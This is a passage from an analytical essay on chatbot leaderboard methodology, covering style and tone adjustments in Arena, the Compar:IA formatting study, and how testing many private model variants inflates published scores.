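| Neutral | −0.0258 | −4 | −0.0463 | −8 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −7 | −0.0516 | −9 |
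| Very negative | −0.0034 | −1 | 0.0008 | 0 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −1 | −0.0048 | −1 |

Length still had the largest coefficient at 0.2381, or 41 points. Headers came to 5 points, lists to 3 and bold text to 2.

Once the fit controlled for tone, emoji didn't help an answer win. If anything, answers with more emoji won slightly less often. But the judge that labeled tone also saw the emoji and probably took them as a sign of enthusiasm, so controlling for tone may have removed any effect the emoji had.

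Every answer has exactly one tone label, so we measure the effect of tone by comparing two labels. Going from neutral to very positive adds 0.0285 + 0.0258, or 0.0543, to the log-odds. That is about 9 points if each label column holds 1 when only the left answer has the label, −1 when only the right one does, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues did not state whether they had rescaled these columns to one standard deviation, as LMSYS did with the first four features. If they did, the effect is larger. For example, if exactly one answer is very positive in a quarter of battles, and exactly one is neutral in a quarter, each column has a standard deviation of one half and the switch adds about 19 points.

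The win rates that Chen and colleagues published suggest a much larger effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which corresponds to 98 points, and beat negative ones 78% of the time. But these are raw counts, not adjusted for which models wrote the answers. When the fit controls for the models but not for length or markdown, switching from neutral to very positive adds 15 points, or 31 on the rescaled reading. Controlling for length and markdown as well reduces this to 9 points, or 19 rescaled. So most of the advantage that very positive answers had in the raw counts probably came from the models that wrote them, and part of the rest from length and formatting.

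Negative answers did even worse than neutral ones, so the coefficients support a preference for friendliness rather than the general preference for emotional expressiveness that Chen and colleagues infer. The exception is very negative answers, which beat neutral answers 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because some users ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke and prefer the one that plays along.

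The right tone thus depends on the request, but a single coefficient for each label averages over all requests. Findeis and colleagues found a similar dependence in PRISM, which contains about 8,000 rated conversations on controversial and value-laden topics. Like Arena's voters, PRISM's raters favored long, confident and factually correct answers, but they preferred more polite and less casual language.

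When the ranking controlled for tone and emoji as well as style, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 dropped. Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued tone, rose noticeably.

### Tone and correctness

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is observational and that positive answers may also be better answers. LMArena's own examples of each label show how this could happen, because the neutral and negative answers are both wrong. In the neutral example, a user asks for a ten-word sentence in which each word is one letter longer than the last. The chatbot writes nine words, and their lengths do not follow the pattern. In the negative example, a user says that Sally has three brothers and each brother has two sisters, then asks how many sisters Sally has. The chatbot remarks that the user needn't have specified that Sally is a girl, then answers seven when the correct answer is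 one.

A voter who rejects the second answer may dislike the remark or may have noticed the mistake, but the regression has no variable for mistakes. If wrong answers were more often neutral or negative in tone, part of the penalty for those tones would be a penalty for errors, and a friendly, accurate model would lose points it had earned.

Chen and colleagues planned to add sentiment control to all leaderboard categories soon. The default ranking does not seem to include it today, although the evidence is indirect. *RSI Arena*, which follows Arena's style control, has no columns for emoji or tone.

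### How much of the gap was tone

The case shows that a developer can gain many places by tuning a model to the taste of Arena's voters. Meta's chief executive said so, and the downloadable version shows roughly how the model ranked without that tuning. It is much harder to tell how many of the thirty places came from tone.

Style control alone moved the experimental version from second to fifth place, with an adjusted score of 1,307, according to The Decoder. The raw and adjusted scores come from separate fits, and only gaps between models within one fit are meaningful, so the 110-point drop from the raw score does not measure the effect of style. The small change in rank suggests that length and markdown, given their usual effect on votes, explain only part of the model's success. Tone adds little on these coefficients. Even if every answer from the experimental version had been very positive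 and every rival's neutral, the adjustment would be about 9 points, or 19 on the rescaled reading.

Both adjustments could be too small for this model. The experimental Maverick seems to have been wordy and enthusiastic almost all the time, and the fit can count much of the effect of such a constant style as the model's own strength. The top sentiment label also covers everything from cheerful to gushing. If voters preferred gushing answers to cheerful ones, that preference would still raise Maverick's adjusted score.

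The two versions may also have differed in ways unrelated to style. In its launch post, Meta describes how it trained Maverick in general, with reinforcement learning on prompts it repeatedly filtered to keep only those of medium or high difficulty, but not what it changed for the chat version. That version may have understood casual questions better or refused fewer of them, and voters would have been right to reward either improvement. Some of its lead could also be luck, since Meta had tested 27 private variants before the Llama 4 release. Isolating the effect of tone would require showing voters the same answers in both cheerful and plain wording.

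This uncertainty matters for anyone who uses Arena to compare reward models. Suppose a developer had trained these two Mavericks from the same starting model, using a different reward model for each. The ranking would strongly favor the reward model behind the experimental version, but the developer could not tell from the scores whether that model had rewarded more helpful answers or just longer, more enthusiastic ones. Adjusting for style and tone would remove some of the effect of length and enthusiasm, and perhaps some of the effect of helpfulness too.

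### The tested model must be the released one

In April 2025 Arena promised to update its policies, and Digital Watch soon reported that it had done so. Under Arena's current rules, the leaderboard lists only models that are generally available to the public. A company can publish a score shortly before the official release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release and commit publicly to releasing it within two weeks.

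If the released model differs from the one tested, Arena removes the entry until it has evaluated the model again. Arena also treats the score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. These votes come from battles with the publicly available model, so they provide a check that does not depend on what the company says.

Under these rules, Meta could not have kept the experimental version's score on the leaderboard while releasing a different Maverick. It could still have tuned the model the same way, as long as it released the tuned version.

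## The French Compar:IA arena and the limits of adjusting for style

Neither LMSYS's analysis of style nor the later analysis of tone could show whether adjusting for these features removes a bias or takes deserved credit away from better answers. The most detailed attempt to find out uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024.

Compar:IA works much like Arena. According to *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), users don't need an account, and schools and universities use the site widely. In September 2026, Simonas Zilinskas of Compar:IA, with Maayeesha Farzana and Christophe Benavent of Université Paris Dauphine-PSL, published *What Wins a Vote?*, an analysis of the site's votes.

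### The text the voter had seen

Zilinskas and colleagues used the data Compar:IA released in July 2026. They dropped ties and kept the last decisive vote in each French conversation, which left 137,293 votes. The site paired the models at random in 72% of these battles, and users chose them in another 19%. The ranking covers the 116 models with at least 100 battles.

In 11% of the battles, the user kept chatting after the vote, so the stored conversation includes answers that the voter had not read when they voted. Zilinskas and colleagues measured only the text before the vote. They also left out the reasoning that some models write before they answer, although the site shows it to voters in a separate panel.

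They then measured formatting (bold passages, headers, lists, code blocks and emoji), length in tokens, and language properties such as readability and variety of vocabulary. The regression has the same form as LMSYS's style control but uses the plain difference between two answers rather than the relative difference, so its coefficients are not directly comparable with those LMSYS reported in 2024.

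The study gives each coefficient as the change in the odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation difference. With a coefficient of +19%, an answer that is one standard deviation ahead should win 54.3% of decisive votes against an otherwise equal rival, equivalent to a lead of about 30 points on the Arena scale.

### Bold text and vocabulary

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
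|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

Most of these numbers shrink from left to right because, as in the 2024 data, the features tend to occur together. The coefficients for headers and lists each fall by about 60% once the fit includes the other formatting features. With length and language in the fit, lists have no clear association with winning.

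The last column uses only the 127,092 battles for which every language measure exists. On those battles, the estimate for bold was +20.4% without adjusting for length and language, so the smaller sample does not explain the drop to +11.0%.

Length had the largest coefficient when Zilinskas and colleagues added it to the formatting features, which is consistent with LMSYS's finding that length was the dominant feature. Its coefficient shrank considerably only when they added the language measures, and in the full fit its effect is only +8.3%, or about 14 points. One of those measures is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so it carries much of the same information as length, and the regression divides their shared effect between them.

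To measure vocabulary variety independently of length, the study calculates the share of distinct words in a 50-token window as it slides through the answer, then averages the results. This moving average has an effect of +16.8%, or about 27 points, which is larger than the effect of any formatting feature in the full fit. Other measures of variety gave effects between +11.7% and +13.3%.

It is less clear what voters are responding to here, because an answer can have a varied vocabulary either by adding specific details or by swapping in synonyms for effect. Zilinskas and colleagues avoid calling the measure "richness" because technical terms raise it too. Word choice by itself can change some votes. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between text variants with more or fewer of the words that training on human feedback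 probably encourages. They preferred the variants with more of these words by 52.4% to 47.6%, equivalent to a gap of about 17 rating points. When the variant contained "nuanced", the figure fell to 46.6%, perhaps because readers had come to see the word as a sign of AI writing.

The columns for the models also matter. When Zilinskas and colleagues removed them, the apparent advantage of bold text rose from +11.0% to +29.1%, and that of vocabulary variety rose from +16.8% to +32.3%. Much of the 29.1% therefore came from models that use a lot of bold and also win often, for whatever reason.

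### Why bold matters less in longer conversations

In 89% of the battles, the user voted after a single prompt. When the fit included only formatting, bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% in those battles and by 7.4% in battles where the user sent at least two prompts before voting. These effects equal about 46 and 12 points on the Arena scale. When the fit also included length and language, the effect of bold text still fell from 15.8% to 3.1%, while the effect of vocabulary variety hardly changed.

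One explanation is that voters rely on visible structure when they have little else to judge by. After several turns, they have also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections, so bold phrases may count for less. Zilinskas and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, because users chose how long their conversations lasted. Those who continue may have harder tasks, be undecided because the first two answers were equally good, or read more closely anyway. Any of these differences could reduce the coefficient for bold even if conversation length had no effect on how people judge formatting.

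Part of the drop may also come from how formatting is counted. The counts cover all the text up to the vote, so ten extra bold phrases stand out less in a long conversation than in a single answer. This is probably not the full explanation, because the same is true of lists, and their coefficient barely moved (+9.0% to +7.8%).

### The models that rose and fell

Adjusting for formatting alone left the models in broadly the same order, with a correlation of 0.985 between raw and adjusted scores, but several models near the top moved a long way. Mistral Large 2512 fell from third to 24th and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 15th, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, dropped 48 places, and GPT-5.3 gained 43.

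By default, Compar:IA's website shows a ranking adjusted with its own version of style control. On 27 July 2026, this adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th in the raw ranking to first, and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

The adjusted order probably looks more believable to people who follow AI models, but that impression comes from other rankings and tests, so it is weak evidence that the adjustment works. The adjustment also made at least one oddity worse. The lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranked fourth both before and after adjustment, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th.

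### Comparing the rankings with capability benchmarks

A better check needs a measure of ability that does not come from votes. Zilinskas and colleagues used benchmark results from the research group Epoch AI, including its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They matched exact model versions and calculated the rank correlation between each benchmark and each version of the French ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

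| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features | Change from adjusting for formatting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.014 (−0.079 to +0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.011 (−0.063 to +0.035) |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
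| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.142 (−0.485 to +0.097) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.049 (−0.367 to +0.209) |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.014 (−0.149 to +0.073) |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.036 (−0.314 to +0.199) |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. If formatting were only a distraction, removing its influence should have brought the ranking closer to ability. However, the changes are small, and every interval for the formatting adjustment includes zero, with FrontierMath's ending exactly at zero.

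All seven results point in the same direction, but the benchmarks draw on the same pool of models, so if one strong model drops in the adjusted ranking, it can lower several correlations at once. This makes the agreement less surprising than seven fair coins all landing the same way, which happens only once in 64 tries. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, the models that moved most on the live site, have no matching entry in the Capabilities Index, the broadest of the seven comparisons.

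The benchmarks also test different tasks from the ones most visitors ask for. A rough keyword classifier labelled about a third of the prompts as explanation and only 7% as code. Adjusting for style could therefore make the ranking reflect the quality of everyday explanations better without bringing it any closer to the FrontierMath ranking.

Zilinskas and colleagues made the same comparison with Arena's text rankings from July 2026. The formatting adjustment raised the correlation slightly in all four cases, by 0.008 to 0.072, but every interval again includes zero. Closer agreement with Arena would not show that the ranking had become more accurate, because both groups of voters may share the same preferences.

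### Bias or quality

The coefficient for bold may mean that bold text wins votes whatever the answer contains, in which case adjusting for it removes a bias. But it may instead reflect better models organizing their answers more clearly, and the adjustment would then remove part of what made those answers better.

We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right. Suppose two equally strong models meet in 1,000 battles. In each battle, one answer has one standard deviation more bold text than the other, and the answer with more bold wins 543 times. Perhaps the answers are equally good and some voters prefer more bold. Or perhaps voters ignore bold and always pick the better answer, and the answer with more bold is better 543 times because models use more bold when they have clear points to make.

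The data are the same under both stories, so the regression returns +19% either way and makes the same deduction from models that use a lot of bold. To tell the stories apart, it would also need a measure of each answer's quality apart from its appearance, which the votes were supposed to provide.

The study's further checks have the same problem. Models that format more have higher raw scores (a correlation of 0.60), which we would expect if formatting wins votes, but also if good models format more. The bold coefficient is larger among low-scoring models (+20.3%) than among high-scoring ones (+13.5%). This might mean that formatting makes up for weak content, but votes also determined which models counted as low-scoring.

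Formatting can also be part of what makes an answer good. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn from teaching material. A voter may therefore be right to prefer an answer with its main points in bold over a plain version with the same words. Some results by task fit this view. Code blocks had an effect of +13.1% in coding tasks and −6.1% in writing tasks, so voters seem to like them where they are useful. However, bold had a positive coefficient in eight of the nine kinds of task, and it is unlikely to have been equally useful in all of them.

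### Same content, different presentation

Experiments can go further by changing the presentation while keeping the content the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 short questions from Arena and had GPT-4o write pairs of answers meant to differ in only one respect, such as length or structure. Three paid participants judged each pair and explained their choices, and the majority vote determined the preferred answer.

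People chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, whereas arena voters tend to favor longer answers. The added text was mostly padding, so careful readers seem to dislike length when it adds nothing new. This suggests that a good part of the usual advantage of long answers comes from their extra content, and that adjusting for length removes some of the credit for quality. Work on reward models supports this. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Bu and colleagues tried two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length. Both made the models worse at predicting people's choices and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people favor the longer answer.

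The results for structure were very different. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the human rate as equal. Since the reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of the pairs, the majority must have chosen the structured version in at least roughly three-quarters of them. But a majority vote among three people exaggerates individual preferences. If each participant had a 67% chance of choosing the structured version, the majority would choose it about 75% of the time.

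These pairs may also not fully isolate structure. GPT-4o may have changed more than the layout while rewriting. The appendix prints an instruction to remove flattery for the step that should have turned structured answers back into prose. That may be just a copying error, but it leaves unclear how the plain versions were made.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found a much weaker preference. Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, in random order. Overall, they chose markdown 57% of the time, give or take about 13 percentage points. One chose it in 63% of pairs and the other in half, and they agreed on 53%, little better than chance. Four of the five AI judges in the study chose markdown in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

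The result is good evidence that those AI judges like markdown more than these two readers did, but much weaker evidence about people in general. The interval runs from 44% to 70%, so it is compatible with no preference or with one far larger than the French coefficient for bold suggests. One of the two readers had also designed the experiment. Together, the two studies make it likely that people somewhat prefer structured text even when the content is the same. Neither study tested whether the structure helped people understand the answer.

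### The same text, streamed or all at once

Compar:IA has run a randomized experiment on how answers appear on the screen, though not on their formatting. In March 2026 the site began storing first answers to save money. If a visitor entered a prompt that the same model had answered recently, the software chose at random whether to request a new answer, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it, or replay a stored one. The developers meant replays to look like normal writing, but a fault shortened the pauses, and the typical replay finished in 0.3 seconds.

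Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points. Among 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of the time when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. That gap equals about 200 points on the Arena scale, several times the effect of any formatting feature in the French study. The site's designers had expected faster answers to have the advantage.

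The prompts were unusual, since only repeated prompts could trigger a replay and the ten most common account for 62% of the eligible answers. Still, the penalty extended beyond short factual questions. It was 19 points for answers under 300 characters and 48 points for those over 1,500.

This makes it more plausible that formatting could sway the same voters regardless of content. Compar:IA lets voters attach labels to their choice, and for identical text they were 23 percentage points less likely to call a replayed answer complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. They seem to have mistaken their reaction to how the answer appeared for a judgment of its content. Someone who votes for a well-formatted answer because it seems more thorough could be making the same mistake.

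### Asking voters to judge more carefully

Asking voters to rate accuracy separately may not stop presentation from misleading them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then replaced the single overall rating with separate ratings for several aspects of an answer. This made the language models noticeably better at judging factual accuracy, but it did not significantly improve the crowd workers' ratings, perhaps because they couldn't spot the errors.

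For *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained paid annotators to compare how 15 models handled social situations, such as an awkward meeting between former colleagues. Annotators had to justify each choice with specific points from the answers, not vague praise such as "clearer". At least three people judged each battle, and reviewers discarded a batch of an annotator's work if too little of it passed inspection. The longer answer won in only 51% of comparisons.

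The written justifications may not be the reason for this, because the task differed from an ordinary arena in other ways. The models played a character who speaks one to three sentences at a time, and their answers had no rich formatting. Style had so little room to vary that it might not have mattered much even to careless voters. A written justification also can't guarantee that the stated reason was the real one, as the labels on the replayed French answers show. A fair test would give the same ordinary pairs of answers to two groups of voters and require reasons from only one of them.

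### A trial that an arena could run

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend the kind of randomized trial that LMSYS had hoped to run in 2024. Compar:IA already has most of what such a trial needs. It could take a stored answer, strip the formatting from one copy, and show both copies side by side at the same speed. If people truly preferred the formatted copy 54.3% of the time, as the coefficient for bold implies, about 1,060 decisive votes would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Compar:IA has collected that many every five days on average.

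Such a trial would show how many votes are due to formatting alone. That effect would not necessarily be a bias, because readers might prefer the formatted copy because it is easier to use. Asking them a few questions about the content afterwards would help show whether it is.

Until an arena runs such a trial, Zilinskas and colleagues advise publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and stating what the adjustment may remove. The gap between a model's two ranks, which was 46 places for GPT-5.3 on the French site, shows how much its position depends on measured style.

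## Private testing before release and the choice of the best score

Before a release, a developer can enter several versions of a model in Arena under code names, compare their scores and release the one that did best. That version may be the one people like most, but it may also have been lucky in its votes. The more versions the developer tries, the more luck the best score is likely to contain. Publishing raw and style-adjusted rankings side by side would show how much a score depends on style, but not how many versions the developer tried.

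Most of the public evidence on this practice comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Arena by researchers at the AI company Cohere, with coauthors from five universities and the Allen Institute for AI. LMArena answered it point by point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

Both sides have a stake. Cohere competes on Arena, and some of the paper's authors had been entering its models there since March 2024. They began the study after noticing that one of these models, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models. When they asked Arena about it in November 2024, they learned that some companies were testing several variants privately. The paper discloses all of this. Arena now sells evaluations to model developers, and LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with. Constantin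 (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, for The Next Web, that this business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026.

### How the audit counted private variants

Arena removes private battles from the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues collected their own data. Between January and March 2025, they used a script to gather 5,864 battles from the site. In each battle, the script asked both models who they were and who had trained them, then asked an easy question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Because the models had named themselves, Arena's filter should have kept these votes out of the ranking.

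The researchers counted a model as a private variant from Meta if its response had identified it as Llama, trained by Meta, but the site then listed it under an unfamiliar name such as "kronus".

The researchers found 27 variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Cohere had four, which the researchers had entered for the study, and OpenAI, Nvidia, xAI, Reka, Alibaba and StepFun had one or two each. Academic labs had none. In about 500 further battles on Arena's leaderboard for models that can read images, the researchers found another 16 variants from Meta. They could not identify the developers behind 14 other code names.

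A model's responses about its origin are imperfect evidence of who made it. Responses from Arena's own experimental routers, which pass each prompt to another company's model, identified them as ChatGPT or a Google model. Anyone can download and retrain Llama, so responses from another company's version might still name Meta as its maker. The amount of evidence also varies by code name. Responses from kronus identified it as Meta's 73 times, but those from each of the seven "unicorn-engine" variants did so only one to four times. Still, LMArena disputed many of the paper's claims but not this count.

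It is less clear how many of the 27 variants were candidates for the same release. Meta released more than one Llama 4 model, and some variants may have been successive drafts of one model rather than alternatives to each other. The audit also happened to cover the months before the Llama 4 launch. Singh and colleagues think they may have undercounted variants from companies that had fewer launches then.

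### Real gain and inflation

A simple model shows the effect of choosing the best score. Suppose a developer tests N variants whose true Arena scores, the scores they would get from an unlimited number of votes, have a standard deviation of t. The measured scores also contain random error, with a standard deviation of s, because each variant gets a limited number of votes. If the errors are independent of the true scores, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²).

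Let c(N) be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of N measured scores will exceed the variants' mean by an average of c(N)√(t² + s²).

Part of that lead is luck. On average, a variant's true lead is its measured lead multiplied by t²/(t² + s²), the share of the variance that comes from real differences. Applying this to the best variant splits its lead into two parts:

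real gain = c(N)t² / √(t² + s²)

inflation = c(N)s² / √(t² + s²)

Suppose a lab tests 27 variants, and the variants' true scores and the measurement error both have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best measured score will then be about 28 points above the average. About 14 of those points are a real gain, because voters do prefer the chosen variant to a typical one, and the other 14 are inflation from measurement error. A measurement error of this size corresponds to about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, slightly more than Arena's minimum.

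The inflation depends on how many votes each variant gets and how much the variants really differ. The table shows both effects for the best of 27 variants.

| True spread t | Votes per variant | Real gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 38 | 4 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 13 | 16 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 35 | 11 |

Inflation is highest when the variants are identical, because the developer is then choosing on luck alone. As the true differences grow, the top-scoring variant is more likely to be one that people really do prefer. The figures apply when the developer chooses only by Arena score. A company that also weighs its own tests will often pick a different variant, and both the inflation and the real gain in preference will be smaller.

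Votes cast after the developer chooses and releases a variant can remove the inflation. The developer did not use these votes to make the choice, so their errors are as likely to lower the score as to raise it. If Arena computed the score from these votes alone, the expected inflation would be zero.

Pooling old and fresh votes leaves inflation proportional to the old votes' share of the total. In the example with 14 points of inflation, adding 1,200 fresh votes would cut it to about 7 points, and cutting it to 1.4 would take nearly 11,000 fresh votes.

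The real gain in score persists as new votes arrive, because the new voters have the same tastes. If the chosen variant did well because it wrote longer or more cheerful answers, as the experimental Llama 4 Maverick may have, it will keep winning votes for the same reason.

### What the simulations assumed

Singh and colleagues prove that the best of two or more scores is, on average, higher than a typical variant's score whenever the scores vary. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the winner's published score is inflated, which would require comparing that score with the winner's own true score. The proof would apply even if Arena measured every variant perfectly, and in that case the published score would be exactly right.

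The same issue affects the paper's best-known simulation, which estimates how much the best score rises as a developer tests more variants. The May 2025 revision gives two different results. Its summary box still says 10 variants raise the best score by about 100 points, while the text below the box says 20 variants raise it by about 50.

Given c(N), the first result requires the measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second requires about 27. The 65-point figure seems far too large for versions of one model, since the top ten in the July 2025 sample ranking spanned only 63 points.

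In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena pointed out that the original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200, so the result depended entirely on the spread that Singh and colleagues had chosen. Arena also objected that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with random error in their scores. In the revised version, Singh and colleagues simulated battles and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to them. This is more realistic but does not answer the second objection. The size of the lift still depends mainly on how different they assume the variants to be.

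Most of the 50 points would be real gain. If each of the 20 variants had 3,000 votes, the error in each score would be about 6.3 points, and inflation would account for about 3 of the 50 points. An example in the paper's appendix has the same problem. It assumes 50 variants with a true spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes each, and describes a lift of about 56 points as bias. By the formulas above, the lift would be about 47 points, and only 4 of those would be inflation.

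LMArena reports that in its own simulation of identical variants, based on real Arena data, the best score was about 11 points too high after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula for inflation gives about 14 points for this case. Ties may explain part of the difference, because counting a tie as half a win makes votes vary less. The paper's appendix gives nearly 18 points for the same case, but it uses an approximation for c(N) that is about a quarter too high at 50 variants.

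So the two sides roughly agree about inflation itself. Both also accept that it grows slowly with the number of variants and falls with the square root of the number of votes. They disagree mostly about whether to count the real gain as a distortion.

Inflation of 11 points is too large to call negligible, as the note does. In November 2026, it would have lifted a model from eighth place to third. The note also assumes at least 3,000 votes per model, but LMArena wrote that Arena had been announcing scores after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. With 2,000 votes, the inflation would be about 13 points.

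*The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Its conference abstract no longer names Meta, referring only to a provider that tested 27 private variants, and gives no figure for the lift in points. The text of the slides that Singh and colleagues presented also omits that figure, but it keeps the counts of private variants and the tests on the live site.

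### Is the real gain a problem?

*Feedback on Figure 7* argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers select their best model. This is largely right for someone choosing between released models. If a company has ten versions and releases the one people like most, users get a model they like better, and a high score for that model is accurate.

The argument is weaker when readers use the ranking to compare developers. Singh and colleagues simulated two model families, one slightly weaker on average than the other. The weaker family ranked higher when its developer tested several variants and published the best, while the other developer entered only one.

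With the numbers from the earlier example, suppose the weaker family averages 10 points less than its rival and its developer tests 27 variants. Its published score would be about 18 points above the rival's on average, and it would still lead by 4 after fresh votes removed the inflation. Its released model would be more popular than the rival's, but only because its developer had more chances to find a popular version. The rival might have gained as much from the same number of tests.

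The real gain can also mislead anyone using Arena to compare reward models. Suppose a developer trains ten policies against one reward model and a single policy against another, then publishes the best score for each. If the two reward models are equally good and the true scores of policies trained against the same one have a spread of 10 points, the best of the ten will score about 15 points higher than the single policy. More votes would measure that lead more precisely but wouldn't remove it. To compare the reward models fairly, the developer would have to test the same number of policies for each, choose among them in the same way and report how many there were.

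### Two pairs of Aya-Vision models

Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. They stopped at two copies to limit the demand on volunteers' time. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release based on Cohere's internal tests.

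| Pair | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Approximate 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, identical copies | 1,069 (+19/−23) | 1,052 (+21/−22) | 17 | −13 to +47 |
| Aya-Vision-32B, different versions | 1,097 (+29/−25) | 1,059 (+18/−23) | 38 | +4 to +72 |

The intervals for the gaps are calculated as if the errors in the two scores were independent, using the average of each score's upper and lower margins. On that basis, random error would separate two identical copies by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The first result is therefore unremarkable for scores based on roughly 1,000 votes each, a number estimated from the width of the intervals.

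LMArena made much the same point, saying that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped and that the paper had left the intervals out. The revised version of the paper includes them. LMArena also gave the lower score as 1,054 instead of 1,052, which hardly matters here.

But choosing the best score is still a problem when the intervals overlap. The copies were identical, so the gap between their scores must have come from chance or from some difference in how Arena tested them. Four other models ranked between them. If Cohere had published only the higher score, readers would not have known about the lower one. With errors of this size, publishing the higher score of two identical copies inflates the result by about 6 points on average. The experiment shows how this can happen, but a single pair is too little data to measure the size of the effect.

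The 38-point gap between the two larger models probably exceeds random error. Their separate intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the gap excludes zero, and chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. But Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the highest and lowest the models obtained. If they picked these scores from a larger set of results, a wide gap would be less surprising.

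If the gap between the larger models is real, it partly supports each side. It suggests that two versions a developer considers about equally good can differ noticeably in their appeal to Arena's voters. A 38-point lead means winning about 55% of decisive votes, and nine other models ranked between the two versions. A company that can test both privately therefore has a considerable advantage over one that has to guess. But most of that advantage would come from finding the more popular version, as Arena argues, and little of it from inflating the score.

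### Who could test, and who knew

Singh and colleagues wrote that LMArena had an unstated policy of letting a few preferred companies test many variants privately and withdraw the results. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as LMArena's capacity allowed. It said large labs submit more variants because they develop more models.

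Both accounts can be partly true. The rules for testing an unreleased model may well have been public, but in the same reply LMArena promised that a future version would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. That suggests the existing rules were unclear about this. A small lab could have read them without realizing that it was allowed to enter ten versions and keep one.

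LMArena also pointed out that it had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for labs such as xAI or OpenAI. This is good evidence that Arena did not refuse Cohere. It is weaker evidence that other developers knew the option existed, because Cohere had learned of it in private conversations and at least four of its variants were part of the study.

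The absence of academic labs from the count is also weak evidence of unequal treatment. These labs release few models and the audit lasted only three months, so they may have had nothing to test. They may also not have known about private testing. Distinguishing these explanations from unequal treatment would require a record of which developers asked for private tests and how Arena responded, and neither side published one.

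Singh and colleagues also cite rapid changes at the top of the ranking as a sign that companies had been testing several variants for some time. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead on the 21st. Google had probably been testing more than one version at once, as they suggest, but the dates don't show how many versions it had or whether it chose between them by their Arena scores.

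### The rules in 2026

Arena's rules now explicitly permit developers to test several variants of a model before release, as far as its system allows. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, and a later version of the rules both describe the procedure. Arena gives each unreleased model its own anonymous label and tests it until the score stabilizes or the developer withdraws it. Arena then shares the result privately with the developer and removes the model from the site.

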